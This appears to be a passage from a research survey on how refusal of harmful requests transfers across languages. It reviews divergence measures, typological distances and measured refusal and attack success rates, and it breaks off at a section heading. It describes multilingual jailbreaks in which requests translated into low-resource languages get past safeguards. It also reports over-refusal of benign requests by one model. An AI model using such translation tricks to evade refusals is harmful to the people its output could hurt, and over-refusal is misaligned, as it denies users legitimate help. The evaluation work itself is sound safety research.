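For a model that fails in some languages, one can instead estimate how much worse it does across the whole population of languages than on its training languages. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each violation by its square, so exceeding the threshold by 30 percentage points counts as 0.09. To estimate the gap to within 0.1 on this scale, their simplest method needs 3,506 randomly drawn languages, roughly half of all living languages. They also prove that, in the worst case, every method needs a number of languages that grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

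Tested languages are not a random sample. Aziz and colleagues chose theirs to fill three tiers based on the amount of web data, with ten languages in the top tier and six in the bottom. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that of the 14 languages in the original PolyRefuse, only Yoruba is low-resource by standard criteria. Languages with datasets and available translators are the easiest to test, and models probably refuse best in them. A sample chosen this way would make refusal look more reliable than it is in other languages.

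A guarantee about randomly drawn languages also offers little protection against an attacker, who can look for one of the 10% or 14% that may still fail. If a developer then trains the model on languages that failed, those languages no longer count as independent evidence, and a new guarantee needs a fresh sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to requirements the model still violates. They prove that, under strong assumptions about the optimiser, the resulting model satisfies every requirement used in training. They leave open how many training languages it would take for refusal to carry over to the rest.

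## How well distance between languages predicts transfer in ordinary language tasks

Developers cannot test refusal in every language, and a statistical guarantee for untested languages requires testing a large random sample of languages. It takes less work to measure how far each language is from English and predict the loss of refusal from that distance. Too few languages have refusal data to judge this approach well, but researchers have measured how ordinary skills, such as tagging words or answering questions, transfer across dozens of languages.

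Early research on cross-lingual transfer mostly dealt with one task at a time, often in closely related languages. Multilingual encoders, models that turn text in about 100 languages into vectors, allowed broader tests because researchers could train one on a task in English and test it in other languages. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) combined nine tasks covering 40 languages. The encoder mBERT, pretrained on Wikipedia, scored 16.5 points lower in other languages than in English at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The gap was 25.0 points on one reading comprehension test and 25.5 points in part-of-speech tagging. XLM-R, a larger encoder with over ten times as much training text, had smaller gaps on the first two tasks, 10.2 and 16.3 points, but its gap in part-of-speech tagging was still 24.3. The number of Wikipedia articles in a language correlated at about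 0.8 with mBERT's score on most tasks, but only at about 0.35 on part-of-speech tagging and recognising names.

### Distances between English datasets

The most systematic tests of divergence measures compare datasets within English. In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) trained a small encoder on one dataset and tested it on another, for 130 source-target pairs. They correlated the drop in performance with 12 measures of the distance between the datasets, five of which are shown in the table.

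| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Recognising names | Judging sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD (one of four kernels) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure was best on all three tasks. The highest correlations with performance loss were 0.48 for tagging, 0.50 for recognizing names and 0.72 for sentiment. If the relation is linear, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in that loss. Simple word-frequency measures did about as well as measures computed from the encoder's vectors.

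Kashyap and colleagues excluded multilingual work because they expected distances between languages to need different measures. English, for example, shares almost no words with Amharic or Thai, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies is close to its maximum for both pairs. The proxy A-distance is also close to its maximum wherever a classifier can easily recognise the language. A measure that gives nearly the same value for every language cannot predict which of them will lose the most performance.

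### Drop from the source and drop from the target

Performance can also fall because the new domain is harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give the example of a model that scores 90 on the domain it was trained on and 75 on a new one. The source drop is 15 points. If the same kind of model would score 80 after training on the new domain, the target drop is only 5 points, and the other 10 reflect the new domain's difficulty. If it would score 70, the target drop is −5, and training on the source domain worked better.

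The same distinction applies to refusal. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and 50% in Swahili, and that training directly on Swahili examples would raise the Swahili rate only to 60%. The source drop is 40 points, of which 10 come from training in English rather than Swahili and 30 from the model's general weakness in Swahili.

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 models on seven English tasks. Some models were fine-tuned on the source domain. Others were large language models given only a few worked examples in the prompt, and for these a shift meant that the examples and the question came from different domains. The table gives the rank correlation between each drop and the Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies.

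| Task | Fine-tuned: source drop | Fine-tuned: target drop | Few-shot: source drop | Few-shot: target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment about specific aspects | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Writing questions | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
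| Summarising | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Writing titles | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

For fine-tuned models, the divergence predicted losses fairly well in the two sentiment tasks and poorly in most others. It barely predicted losses for few-shot models, partly because those losses were small. Their average drop was at most 3.4 points on any task, compared with 23 points for fine-tuned models on the hardest task. Refusal training changes a model's weights, so the fine-tuned models are probably the closer comparison.

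The bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits the source drop, but in these results the divergence tracked the target drop more closely. The ideal joint error λ, which grows when the target domain is hard and is not measured by a divergence between inputs, may explain this. In five of the seven tasks, the difference in difficulty between the two domains correlated at 0.86 or more with the source drop of fine-tuned models.

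The results of Hu and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison across languages. When they trained mBERT on tagging data in each target language instead of English, its average score rose from 71.5 to 89.8. The target drop was about 18 points, less than the source drop of 25.5. For recognising names, the average rose from 62.2 to 88.3, a target drop of about 26 points, slightly more than the source drop of 23.6. Training on only 1,000 labelled examples per language gave scores of 87.6 in tagging and 77.9 in recognising names.

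### A statistic that includes the model

The distances above take no account of what the particular model has learned. Atwell, Sicilia and colleagues (2022), in *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing*, tested a statistic from domain adaptation theory that includes the model. A discourse parser labels how two pieces of text relate, for example as cause and effect. For a parser h and a class H of alternatives, the h-discrepancy is

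D = max |ε_S(g, h) − ε_T(g, h)|, over all g in H,

the largest difference between the two domains in how often some alternative g disagrees with h. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic later used much the same idea.

For yes/no labels, Atwell and colleagues prove that the parser's error changes between source and target by at most D + λ, on average over random target samples. If D and λ are small, the parser should transfer well. A large D is much less informative, since the error may still hardly change.

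They compared D with the actual change in error in more than 2,400 experiments on six English datasets, which included news, biomedical papers, TED talks and fiction. D had a linear correlation of 0.76 and a rank correlation of 0.83 with the change. Four standard statistics for detecting differences between samples, including the MMD, had linear correlations of 0.34 to 0.50.

The linear correlation was 0.95 when training and test data came from the same distribution and 0.70 when they came from different ones. Shifts between languages could be harder still, because D, like Rosenfeld and Garg's discrepancy, is large for both good and bad models if a classifier in H can recognise the language.

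### Distances between languages

Researchers also compute distances between languages from linguists' databases, which record properties such as word order, sounds and family. These distances require no text from the user or model. LangRank, a tool from 2019, uses such distances to choose a source language for a given target. *Less is More* (2025) still used LangRank as a test bed for comparing sets of features in parsing, translation, tagging and linking names to database entries.

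Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023), in *Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned mBERT separately in 15 languages to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested each version in the other languages. Accuracy fell as distance increased on all five measures they tried, but the correlations were weak, ranging from −0.17 for sound inventory to −0.34 for family relationship, with syntax at −0.32. The correlations were much stronger when English was the only source language, ranging from −0.49 to −0.74, with syntax the strongest.

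English is usually the source language for refusal too, so the second set of figures seems more relevant, but it covers only 14 target languages. The ones closest to English, such as German and French, also have far more text online than Swahili and Urdu. The correlation could therefore reflect the amount of training data as much as grammar. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes the related problem that performance per language declines as more languages share a model's parameters, especially for languages with little data and those far from the others.

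In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of typology from that of data. They used the ATLAS project's measurements of how much pretraining on one language helps a model with another, for 552 ordered pairs of 24 languages. Overall typological similarity had almost no correlation with transfer (0.04). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted transfer much better using 387 separate features of each language.

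| Prediction method | Correlation with measured transfer |
|---|---|
| Overall similarity alone | 0.04 |
| Similarity, script, family and geography in a linear model | 0.16 |
| Random forest on script, family, region and Wikipedia size | 0.62 |
| Random forest on typological features | 0.71 |
| Same, when both languages in the pair are new | 0.41 |

In every row except the last, the test pairs contained one language that the model had not seen. With 24 languages, the difference between 0.62 and 0.71 was not statistically reliable, and tuning the typological model more strictly lowered its score to 0.58. When the forest has seen one language in a pair, it may already have learned whether that language is generally a good source, which would help explain the lower score when both are new. That knowledge does not help a developer who always transfers from English and wants to rank the target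 languages.

English was the best source language on average in the raw data. After Harmsen and colleagues adjusted for resources, script, family and geography, Marathi and Filipino came out ahead, though the exact ranking varied between runs.

A direct measure of how well a model handles each language predicts transfer better than any of these distances. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared the translation quality of 14 models with their scores on nine benchmarks. For Phi-4, translation quality correlated at 0.94 with reading comprehension across 115 languages. Median correlations were lower for mathematics (0.72) and for questions that require regional knowledge (0.62). This method requires reference translations, which exist for about 200 languages. It also predicts only skill, and a model that is skilled in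 a language may still fail to refuse harmful requests in it.

### Transfer inside models

In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained a linear classifier, called a probe, for each of 17 languages to recognise errors in subject–verb agreement from the activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Rahbar then tested each probe in the other 16 languages. Across the 272 ordered pairs, accuracy fell as syntactic distance increased, with a correlation of −0.66.

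Probes tested in the language they were trained on were less accurate when that language was more distant from the rest. In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic they did no better than chance, so there was nothing to transfer. Leaving out these four weakened the correlation to −0.47, with a 95% interval, calculated by resampling languages, of −0.77 to +0.18. But the four are also among the five most distant languages, so removing them narrows the range of distances, which can weaken a correlation by itself. These data are not enough to tell whether the correlation weakened for this reason or because the failed probes were removed.

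Rahbar also tried steering, which means adding one language's probe direction to the model's activations while it reads another language. For every source language, steering on average made the model favour grammatical sentences more strongly than adding a random direction of the same size did. This advantage seemed to shrink with distance between the languages (r = −0.22). The trend is highly significant if the 272 language pairs are treated as independent (p = 0.0006), but each language appears in 32 pairs, and a test that treats the 17 languages as the units gives p = 0.155. Other studies of language pairs, including those that compare refusal, need the same correction.

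Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, found that interventions on a model's activations transferred better between similar languages. They tested four models, up to 15 languages and three grammatical constructions. In each language they trained an intervention to change a grammatical choice, such as "is" to "are", and then applied it in the others. The result held for all three constructions in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between individual languages.

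The two results do not necessarily conflict. Boguraev and colleagues selected directions by their effect on the model's output, while Rahbar selected them by how well they separated correct sentences from incorrect ones. Rahbar's test also covered only one model and could have missed a modest effect. It remains unclear whether a direction that controls refusal in English would steadily lose its effect in languages more distant from English.

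### A cross-lingual bound that was never computed

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Linguistic Gap with Phonemic Representations for Robust Cross-lingual Transfer*, applied the theory to languages directly. They proposed writing every language in the International Phonetic Alphabet, so that words that sound alike also look alike. To explain why this should help, they adapted the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. For a single classifier h, languages A and B and n sentences from each, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ

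|ε_A(h) − ε_B(h)| ≤ ½d_HΔH(A, B) + 2√[(V · log(2n) + log(2/δ)) / n],

where d is the value measured on the samples and V plays the same role as the VC dimension. The bound contains no ideal joint error because it assumes one labelling rule for both languages. The statement also omits the condition that this rule must belong to H, so it can fail in the same way as the theorem of Zhao and colleagues.

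Jung and colleagues did not compute the bound. Their encoders represent each token as 768 numbers, so V = 769 for linear classifiers. With the 1,012 sentences per language that they used to compare representations, the sampling term alone would be about 480 percentage points at 95% confidence.

They instead measured the Sinkhorn distance, a fast approximation to the Wasserstein distance, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two languages arrange the same sentences in a similar pattern. CKA ignores where the patterns are located, so adding a large constant to every Swahili vector would make the two languages easy to separate without changing CKA. CKA can therefore be perfect when the HΔH-divergence is at its maximum.

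The phonetic model had smaller gaps. On inference between sentences, it scored 11.0 points lower in Swahili than in English, compared with 17.9 points for mBERT. But mBERT was more accurate in both languages, by about 9 points in English and 2 in Swahili. Across repeated training runs, the gap had a rank correlation of −0.78 with CKA and 0.68 with the Sinkhorn distance. The runs covered only two language pairs, English–Swahili and English–Urdu, so the correlations may largely reflect a difference between Swahili and Urdu. The experiments also trained a separate model in each language, while the theorem concerns one classifier applied to both.

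### Why raw gaps mislead

The gap between a model's scores in two languages also depends on how well it does in the source language. Suppose two models each score 80% as high in other languages as in English. If one scores 10% in English and the other 50%, they score 8% and 40% in the other languages, so their gaps are 2 and 10 points. The stronger model's gap is five times as large, though both transfer equally well. Comparing only their scores in the other languages would also mislead, because the stronger model would seem to transfer better.

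Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score to correct for this. They ask a model each question ten times in the source language and ten times in each target language. Let s be the share of correct answers to a question in the source language and t the average share in the target languages. They fit a line through the origin,

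t ≈ m · s,

and the slope m is the score. A model with perfect transfer has m = 1.

They tested 20 models on mathematics, general academic questions and recall of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. On factual recall, the larger of two open-weight OpenAI models answered 25.4% of target-language questions correctly and the smaller 18.0%, but both had a HAT score of about 0.82, so the larger model recalled more facts without transferring them better. On the academic questions, the gap widened from 2.7 points for Google's Gemma-3-1B to 6.4 points for Gemma-3-27B, while the HAT score rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

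Within the Gemma-3 family, HAT scores rose with size, but more slowly than target accuracy. Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters already scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. Scores improved more clearly between older and newer groups of models, with the median rising from 0.90 to 0.97 in mathematics and from 0.75 to 0.93 on academic questions. Factual recall showed no such improvement, and it was the only task on which a change of script hurt transfer. Bajpai and colleagues caution that some newer models may have seen the test questions during training.

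A similar score could help compare refusal across models. A model that refuses 20% of harmful prompts in English and 10% in Swahili has a smaller gap than one that refuses 95% and 76%, but its refusal transfers less well and it is far less safe in both languages. However, the slope would be hard to estimate for a well-trained model. If the model refuses nearly every English prompt every time, s barely varies, and Bajpai and colleagues found that the score is less certain when the source has little variation.

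### From a correlation to a limit

Across the 20 models, a straight-line fit on source-language accuracy explained more than 94% of the variation in average accuracy in the other languages on each benchmark. Calderon and colleagues instead looked at how a given model's scores varied across domains. They found that its score on the source domain was a poor predictor of its score on a new one, while the score it would get after training on the new domain was usually a good predictor. A developer can predict how a new model will perform in familiar languages much more easily than how a familiar model will perform in a new language, which is the prediction needed where refusal hasn't been tested.

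In ordinary language tasks, measures of how the particular model behaves have predicted transfer better than distances between languages. A correlation of r reduces the typical error of a linear prediction to √(1 − r²) times the error from always guessing the average.

| Predictor | What it predicts | Correlation | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic distance, all language pairs | mBERT's accuracy on inference | −0.32 | 95% |
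| Typological features, both languages new | Benefit from pretraining | 0.41 | 91% |
| Syntactic distance | Accuracy of a transferred probe | −0.66 | 75% |
| Syntactic distance from English | mBERT's accuracy on inference | −0.74 | 68% |
| h-discrepancy | Change in a parser's error | 0.76 | 65% |
| Translation quality | Phi-4's reading comprehension | 0.94 | 35% |

Suppose refusal rates vary between languages with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a measure of distance between languages predicts them with a correlation of 0.7. The prediction errors then have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If they follow a normal distribution, one language in forty will have a refusal rate at least 28 points below the prediction.

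Even this estimate assumes that new languages and models follow the same pattern as the old ones. On the academic questions, a typical newer model that scores 80% in English would score about 74% in other languages, while a line fitted to older models would have predicted 60%. That prediction was too low, but a different training recipe could just as easily make it too high.

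## Measured refusal rates across languages

Researchers began measuring refusal across languages in 2023. In the best-known early study, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, these attacks succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% in high-resource ones. A request counted toward the 79% if it succeeded in any of several low-resource languages, so the rate for a single language was lower.

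The same year, Deng and colleagues released MultiJail, a dataset of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages, from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese. They found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that translation alone was no longer enough to get past the refusals of the commercial models they tested.

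### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. When the model had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), 94.67% of its replies to harmful requests did not facilitate the harm. On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) was 0% without a system prompt and 0.34% on claude.ai.

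These figures pool all seven languages, so the failure rate in one language could be much higher than the average. If the prompts were split evenly among the languages and all the failures were in one, that language's failure rate would be 37% without a system prompt and 3.3% on claude.ai. All seven languages are better resourced than Amharic or Yoruba.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports multilingual safety as a change in score from Gemini 3.0 Pro, so readers cannot determine either model's refusal rate in any language. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes an initial evaluation in several languages, but OpenAI recommends the gpt-oss-safeguard models for classifying content, not for chatting with users.

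DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tested the safety of models' answers in 50 commonly used languages. It wrote 560 questions in Chinese, translated them into English, and then translated all or some of them into the 50 languages, for a total of 9,330 questions. A safe answer that engaged with the question earned 5 points, a refusal 4 and an unsafe answer 0. DeepSeek-R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points, GPT-4o 75.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 88.3%. An external filter that screens conversations raised R1's score to 85.9%.

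Refusal rates are hard to work out from these scores. A model that refused every question would score 80%, more than R1 or GPT-4o. Given its score, R1 could have answered anywhere from 7% to 26% of questions unsafely. DeepSeek classed a language as high-risk for a model if the model scored below 60% in it, and R1 had no such languages even without the filter. But a model could give unsafe answers to 40% of questions in a language and still score 60%.

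On average, most of the models did about as well across the 50 languages as in Chinese and English. When the same points are applied to DeepSeek's results for those two languages, R1 scores 73.7%, GPT-4o 74.6% and Claude 88.6%. The exception was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 80.8% in the two languages and 75.3% across the 50. An average over commonly used languages is weak evidence of how the models perform in underrepresented ones.

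### Results for individual languages

Small open-weight models still show the pattern seen in 2023. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by amount of training data. With plain machine translation, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of prompts in the top tier and nearly 80% in the bottom one. The bottom-tier figures were about 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 35% for Aya-Expanse-8B. Aziz and colleagues found a similar decline in refusals across 23 languages, while the models still answered harmless requests.

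Even among low-resource languages, attack success rates vary widely between models. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports averages of about 1% for one open model and 37% for another.

A benchmark for West African languages also found large losses, in a commercial model. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests in each of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, and matching requests in English. LSR summarises the loss as "Refusal Centroid Drift", defined as

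drift(L) = 1 − R_L / R_EN,

where R_L is the refusal rate in language L and R_EN is the rate in English. A drift of 0.5 would mean that half of the English refusals had disappeared. The published drift figures don't follow this formula. They equal the English rate minus the target rate, which makes the loss look smaller.

| Language | Refusal rate | Drift as published | Drift by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
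| English | about 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The name suggests a movement inside the model, but Faruna acknowledges that the metric uses only refusal rates and does not measure internal representations.

Faruna reads the ranking of languages by refusal rate as evidence that refusal depends on the amount of training data, but 14 requests are too few to establish a ranking. Five refusals out of 14, roughly the result for Igala, give a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 65% for the underlying rate. The comparison with English is also confounded, because the English requests were blunt while the others had a cultural or historical framing that a native speaker might use. The framing could therefore explain some of the drop in refusals, especially since Faruna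 found that such framing also made the model more compliant in English.

The refusal detector searched for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it could miss a refusal written in Yoruba. It also counted very short replies as likely refusals, which could hide some harmful answers.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A single attack success rate mixes several causes of failure. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty. In the paper, the pupils are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer.

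One study tested 16 commercial models on MultiJail's ten languages. Most models ran at four temperature settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million replies in total, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply was safe.

The analysis estimates four main quantities:

| Symbol | Quantity | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| θ | General robustness of a model | The model tends to give safe replies to all prompts |
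| β | Hardness of a prompt | Models tend to give unsafe replies to it, even in English |
| γ | Difficulty of a language | Safe replies are rarer for all prompts in that language |
| τ | Prompt-specific gap | This prompt is harder in this language than β and γ would predict |

For model j, prompt i and language L, the probability of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ(α_i · [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

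where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The term δ adjusts a model's robustness for each language, and α measures how sharply a prompt distinguishes robust models from weak ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

For example, suppose α = 1, a model has θ = 2 and δ = 0, and a prompt has β = −1. The probability of a safe reply in English is σ(3), or 95%. In a language with γ = 0.5, it falls to 92%. If the prompt also has a gap of τ = 2 in that language, the probability falls to 62%.

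The replies alone are not enough to separate γ from τ, because raising γ by 1 for Swahili and lowering every Swahili τ by 1 would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for 40 "anchor" prompts that behave similarly in every language, and assumed that the gaps for these prompts are close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that pulls most gaps towards zero but allows a few to be large.

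They checked the choice of anchors on simulated data. When equal numbers of prompts were harder and easier than expected, at most 4% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable. When half of all prompts were harder and none were easier, 60% were unsuitable, which is worse than choosing at random. When the mixture was similar to their estimate from the real data, 2.5% to 27% were unsuitable, depending on how many prompts had gaps.

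The anchors do not resolve a similar ambiguity between γ and δ. If every model becomes less safe in Swahili by the same amount, the formula can represent this as a harder language or as lower robustness in all the models. The data determine only the difference between δ and γ, so how a shared loss is split between them depends on the statistical assumptions. The estimates of γ are therefore a weak basis for measuring how "difficult" a language is.

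### Models that fail most often in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the attack success rate was highest in English. These 22 included every configuration of Grok, xAI's model family.

| Family | Attack success rate over all languages | Configurations that were least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
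| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

Several of the 22 configurations are the same model at different levels of randomness, so they are not independent evidence. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one setting per model, 6 of 16 models were least safe in English, about the same share as among all 22 configurations.

Grok's attack success rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of this gap came from the versions that do not reason before answering, whose rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models, by contrast, were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

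A second dataset, XSafety, gave a similar result, with 22 of 53 configurations least safe in English. Compared with the first dataset, this group gained eight GPT configurations and lost eight Grok configurations, so whether a model is least safe in English depends partly on the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the pattern. They considered whether the prompts might be more effective in English because they were originally written in English, but they think this unlikely because the pattern differs between model families and also appeared in XSafety. However, the prompts in both datasets were originally in English. If translation made them less explicit, it could make every model look safer in other languages. This could have hidden a real loss of refusal in some models and produced an apparent gain in others.

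### Predicting results for a new language

To test the predictions, Zhang and colleagues held out some of the results, fitted their model to the rest, and measured how well it ranked safe replies above unsafe ones. The AUC was 0.940 when they held out a random fifth of the data and 0.875 when they held out a whole language. Predicting from each model's average safety rate alone gave an AUC of 0.701 in both tests.

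The prompt-specific gaps, τ, did not help with a new language because no data from that language were available to estimate them. Removing τ lowered the AUC from 0.940 to 0.888 in the random test but left it at 0.875 for a held-out language. Predictions for a new language can still use estimates of each model's robustness and each prompt's difficulty. None of the simpler methods tested combined the two, so much of the gain over 0.701 probably comes from combining them.

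An AUC of 0.875 is also little help in predicting how far refusal will fall in the new language, because it measures only the ranking. The model could predict a 3% attack success rate in a language where the true rate is 30% and still score 0.875 by ranking the replies well. A developer could use the ranking to choose which prompts to translate first, but would need to run the translated prompts to find the actual rate.

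### Where the order of languages breaks down

Domain adaptation bounds only set an upper limit on error, so they allow a model to be safer in Bengali than in English. Predicting refusal from distance requires the stronger assumption that refusal falls steadily as languages get further from English. English is at distance zero from itself, the smallest possible distance, so this assumption always predicts that English is the safest language. That prediction was wrong for more than a third of the configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested.

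A distance between texts is the same for every model, so it cannot explain why GPT models tend to be less safe in Swahili than in English while Grok is safer. Distances between a model's internal representations can differ between models, but they still cannot predict that a model will be safer in another language than in English.

The ranking of languages also varies among models that are usually safer in English. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-32B had an attack success rate of 24.4% in Albanian but only 2.8% in Amharic, while Llama-3.3-70B had the reverse order, with 0.6% in Albanian and 9.4% in Amharic. In the experiments of Ifebi and colleagues, Swahili and Hindi were both in the third of four tiers. But Qwen and Aya each failed to refuse at least 95% of Swahili prompts, well above their averages for the bottom tier, while Llama failed to refuse only 15% of Hindi prompts.

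Resource level predicts some of what Zhang and colleagues observed. After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, they found that 44% of the non-anchor prompts were still harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. Models also gave a mix of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt more often in low-resource languages, so a test with one reply per prompt is noisier in these languages.

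Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps. The gaps also had almost no correlation (0.011) with how many more word fragments a translation contained than the English original. Most of this variation is between individual prompts in the same language, so a single number for the distance between two languages cannot capture it.

### Mistranslation

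Some apparent failures of refusal are mistranslations. In one Bengali prompt, the word for illegal drugs became "medicine", which turned a question about drug dealing into one about pharmaceuticals. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 MultiJail translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters found 40 poor or unintelligible and noticed problems in another 66.

The poor translations had larger prompt-specific gaps on average, 0.58 compared with 0.13 for good ones. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps, because poor translations were rare and many well-translated prompts also had large gaps. Mistranslation seems to account for a few extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues found six severe translation errors among the prompts with the largest gaps.

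Translation errors matter more when the failure rate is low. If 4% of the prompts lost their harmful meaning in translation and the judge counted every answer to them as unsafe, the attack success rate would rise by at most 4 points. That is too small to explain why Llama's failures to refuse increased from 8% to nearly 80% in Ifebi and colleagues' test, unless their translations were far worse. But it is larger than the entire attack success rate of the DeepSeek models in Zhang and colleagues' test. As models improve, translation errors will make up a larger share of the measured failures.

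### Failed replies and judging errors

Grok was the only model family with signs that failure to understand prompts was making it look safe, so Zhang and colleagues checked its replies. Using a second model to classify them, they attributed 2.2% of the replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali to this failure. Removing those replies raised the attack success rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English after the same correction. Failure to understand therefore explains little of Grok's better results in these languages.

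It may matter more for other models. Marx and Dunaiski kept 47 filtered MultiJail prompts and sorted the replies into harmful, harmless and unrelated. The mix of replies differed between languages (p < 0.001), but the share of harmful replies did not differ detectably (p = 0.089). The second result is only weak evidence that language has no effect on harm, because the sample was small and every model had its lowest attack success rate in English.

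Ifebi and colleagues risked the opposite error by counting a reply as a successful attack whenever their judge did not label it a refusal. They removed replies in the wrong language or with garbled characters, but a fluent, irrelevant reply would still count as a success. As *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out, a lower refusal rate is not in itself evidence that a model gave harmful answers. Some of the near-total failures that Ifebi and colleagues report in Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic may therefore be less dangerous than they appear.

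A low attack success rate can also result from over-refusal, so benign requests need to be tested too. Neuwinger and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B had an attack success rate near zero in almost every language but refused many benign requests in all of them. Judged only by attacks, its refusal would appear to transfer well across languages.

Judge models can make errors at different rates in different languages. In a check by Zhang and colleagues, two human evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2's safety judgments 93% and 97% of the time. But the check covered only 30 replies per language, and for seven of the ten languages no native speaker took part. In a larger comparison, three judge models disagreed more often in Javanese (16.0%) than in English (9.5%).

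Changing the judge also changes the overall attack success rates. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as judge of the same replies, the rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 28.8% to 32.7% for Grok's least safe configuration. Changes of 3 or 4 percentage points cannot account for Grok's large gap between English and Bengali, but they could change how languages rank for a model that rarely fails.

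### Cultural mismatch

A prompt can keep its literal meaning in translation and still seem less harmful. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 accurately translated prompts with very large gaps between languages, and the speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 referred to American institutions or identity numbers that have no equivalent elsewhere. In five, the request also seemed less threatening, less specific, or different in tone in the target language.

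This suggests that some of the gaps reflect conditional shift. However, the native speakers did not examine prompts with small gaps, where similar mismatches might be just as common, so the 12 cases do not show that culture caused the gaps.

Whether a prompt should be refused is sometimes unclear even in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. One asks how to stop criminals from using the user's own credit card. A model that refuses this prompt in English but answers it in Swahili will appear less safe in Swahili, although its Swahili reply is the better one.

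## Where the loss of refusal arises inside the model

When a model answers a harmful Swahili request that it would refuse in English, the reply alone does not show whether the model failed to represent the request as harmful or represented it as harmful but still did not refuse. Several research groups have compared models' activations across languages to find out, and their conclusions conflict.

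### The harmfulness direction

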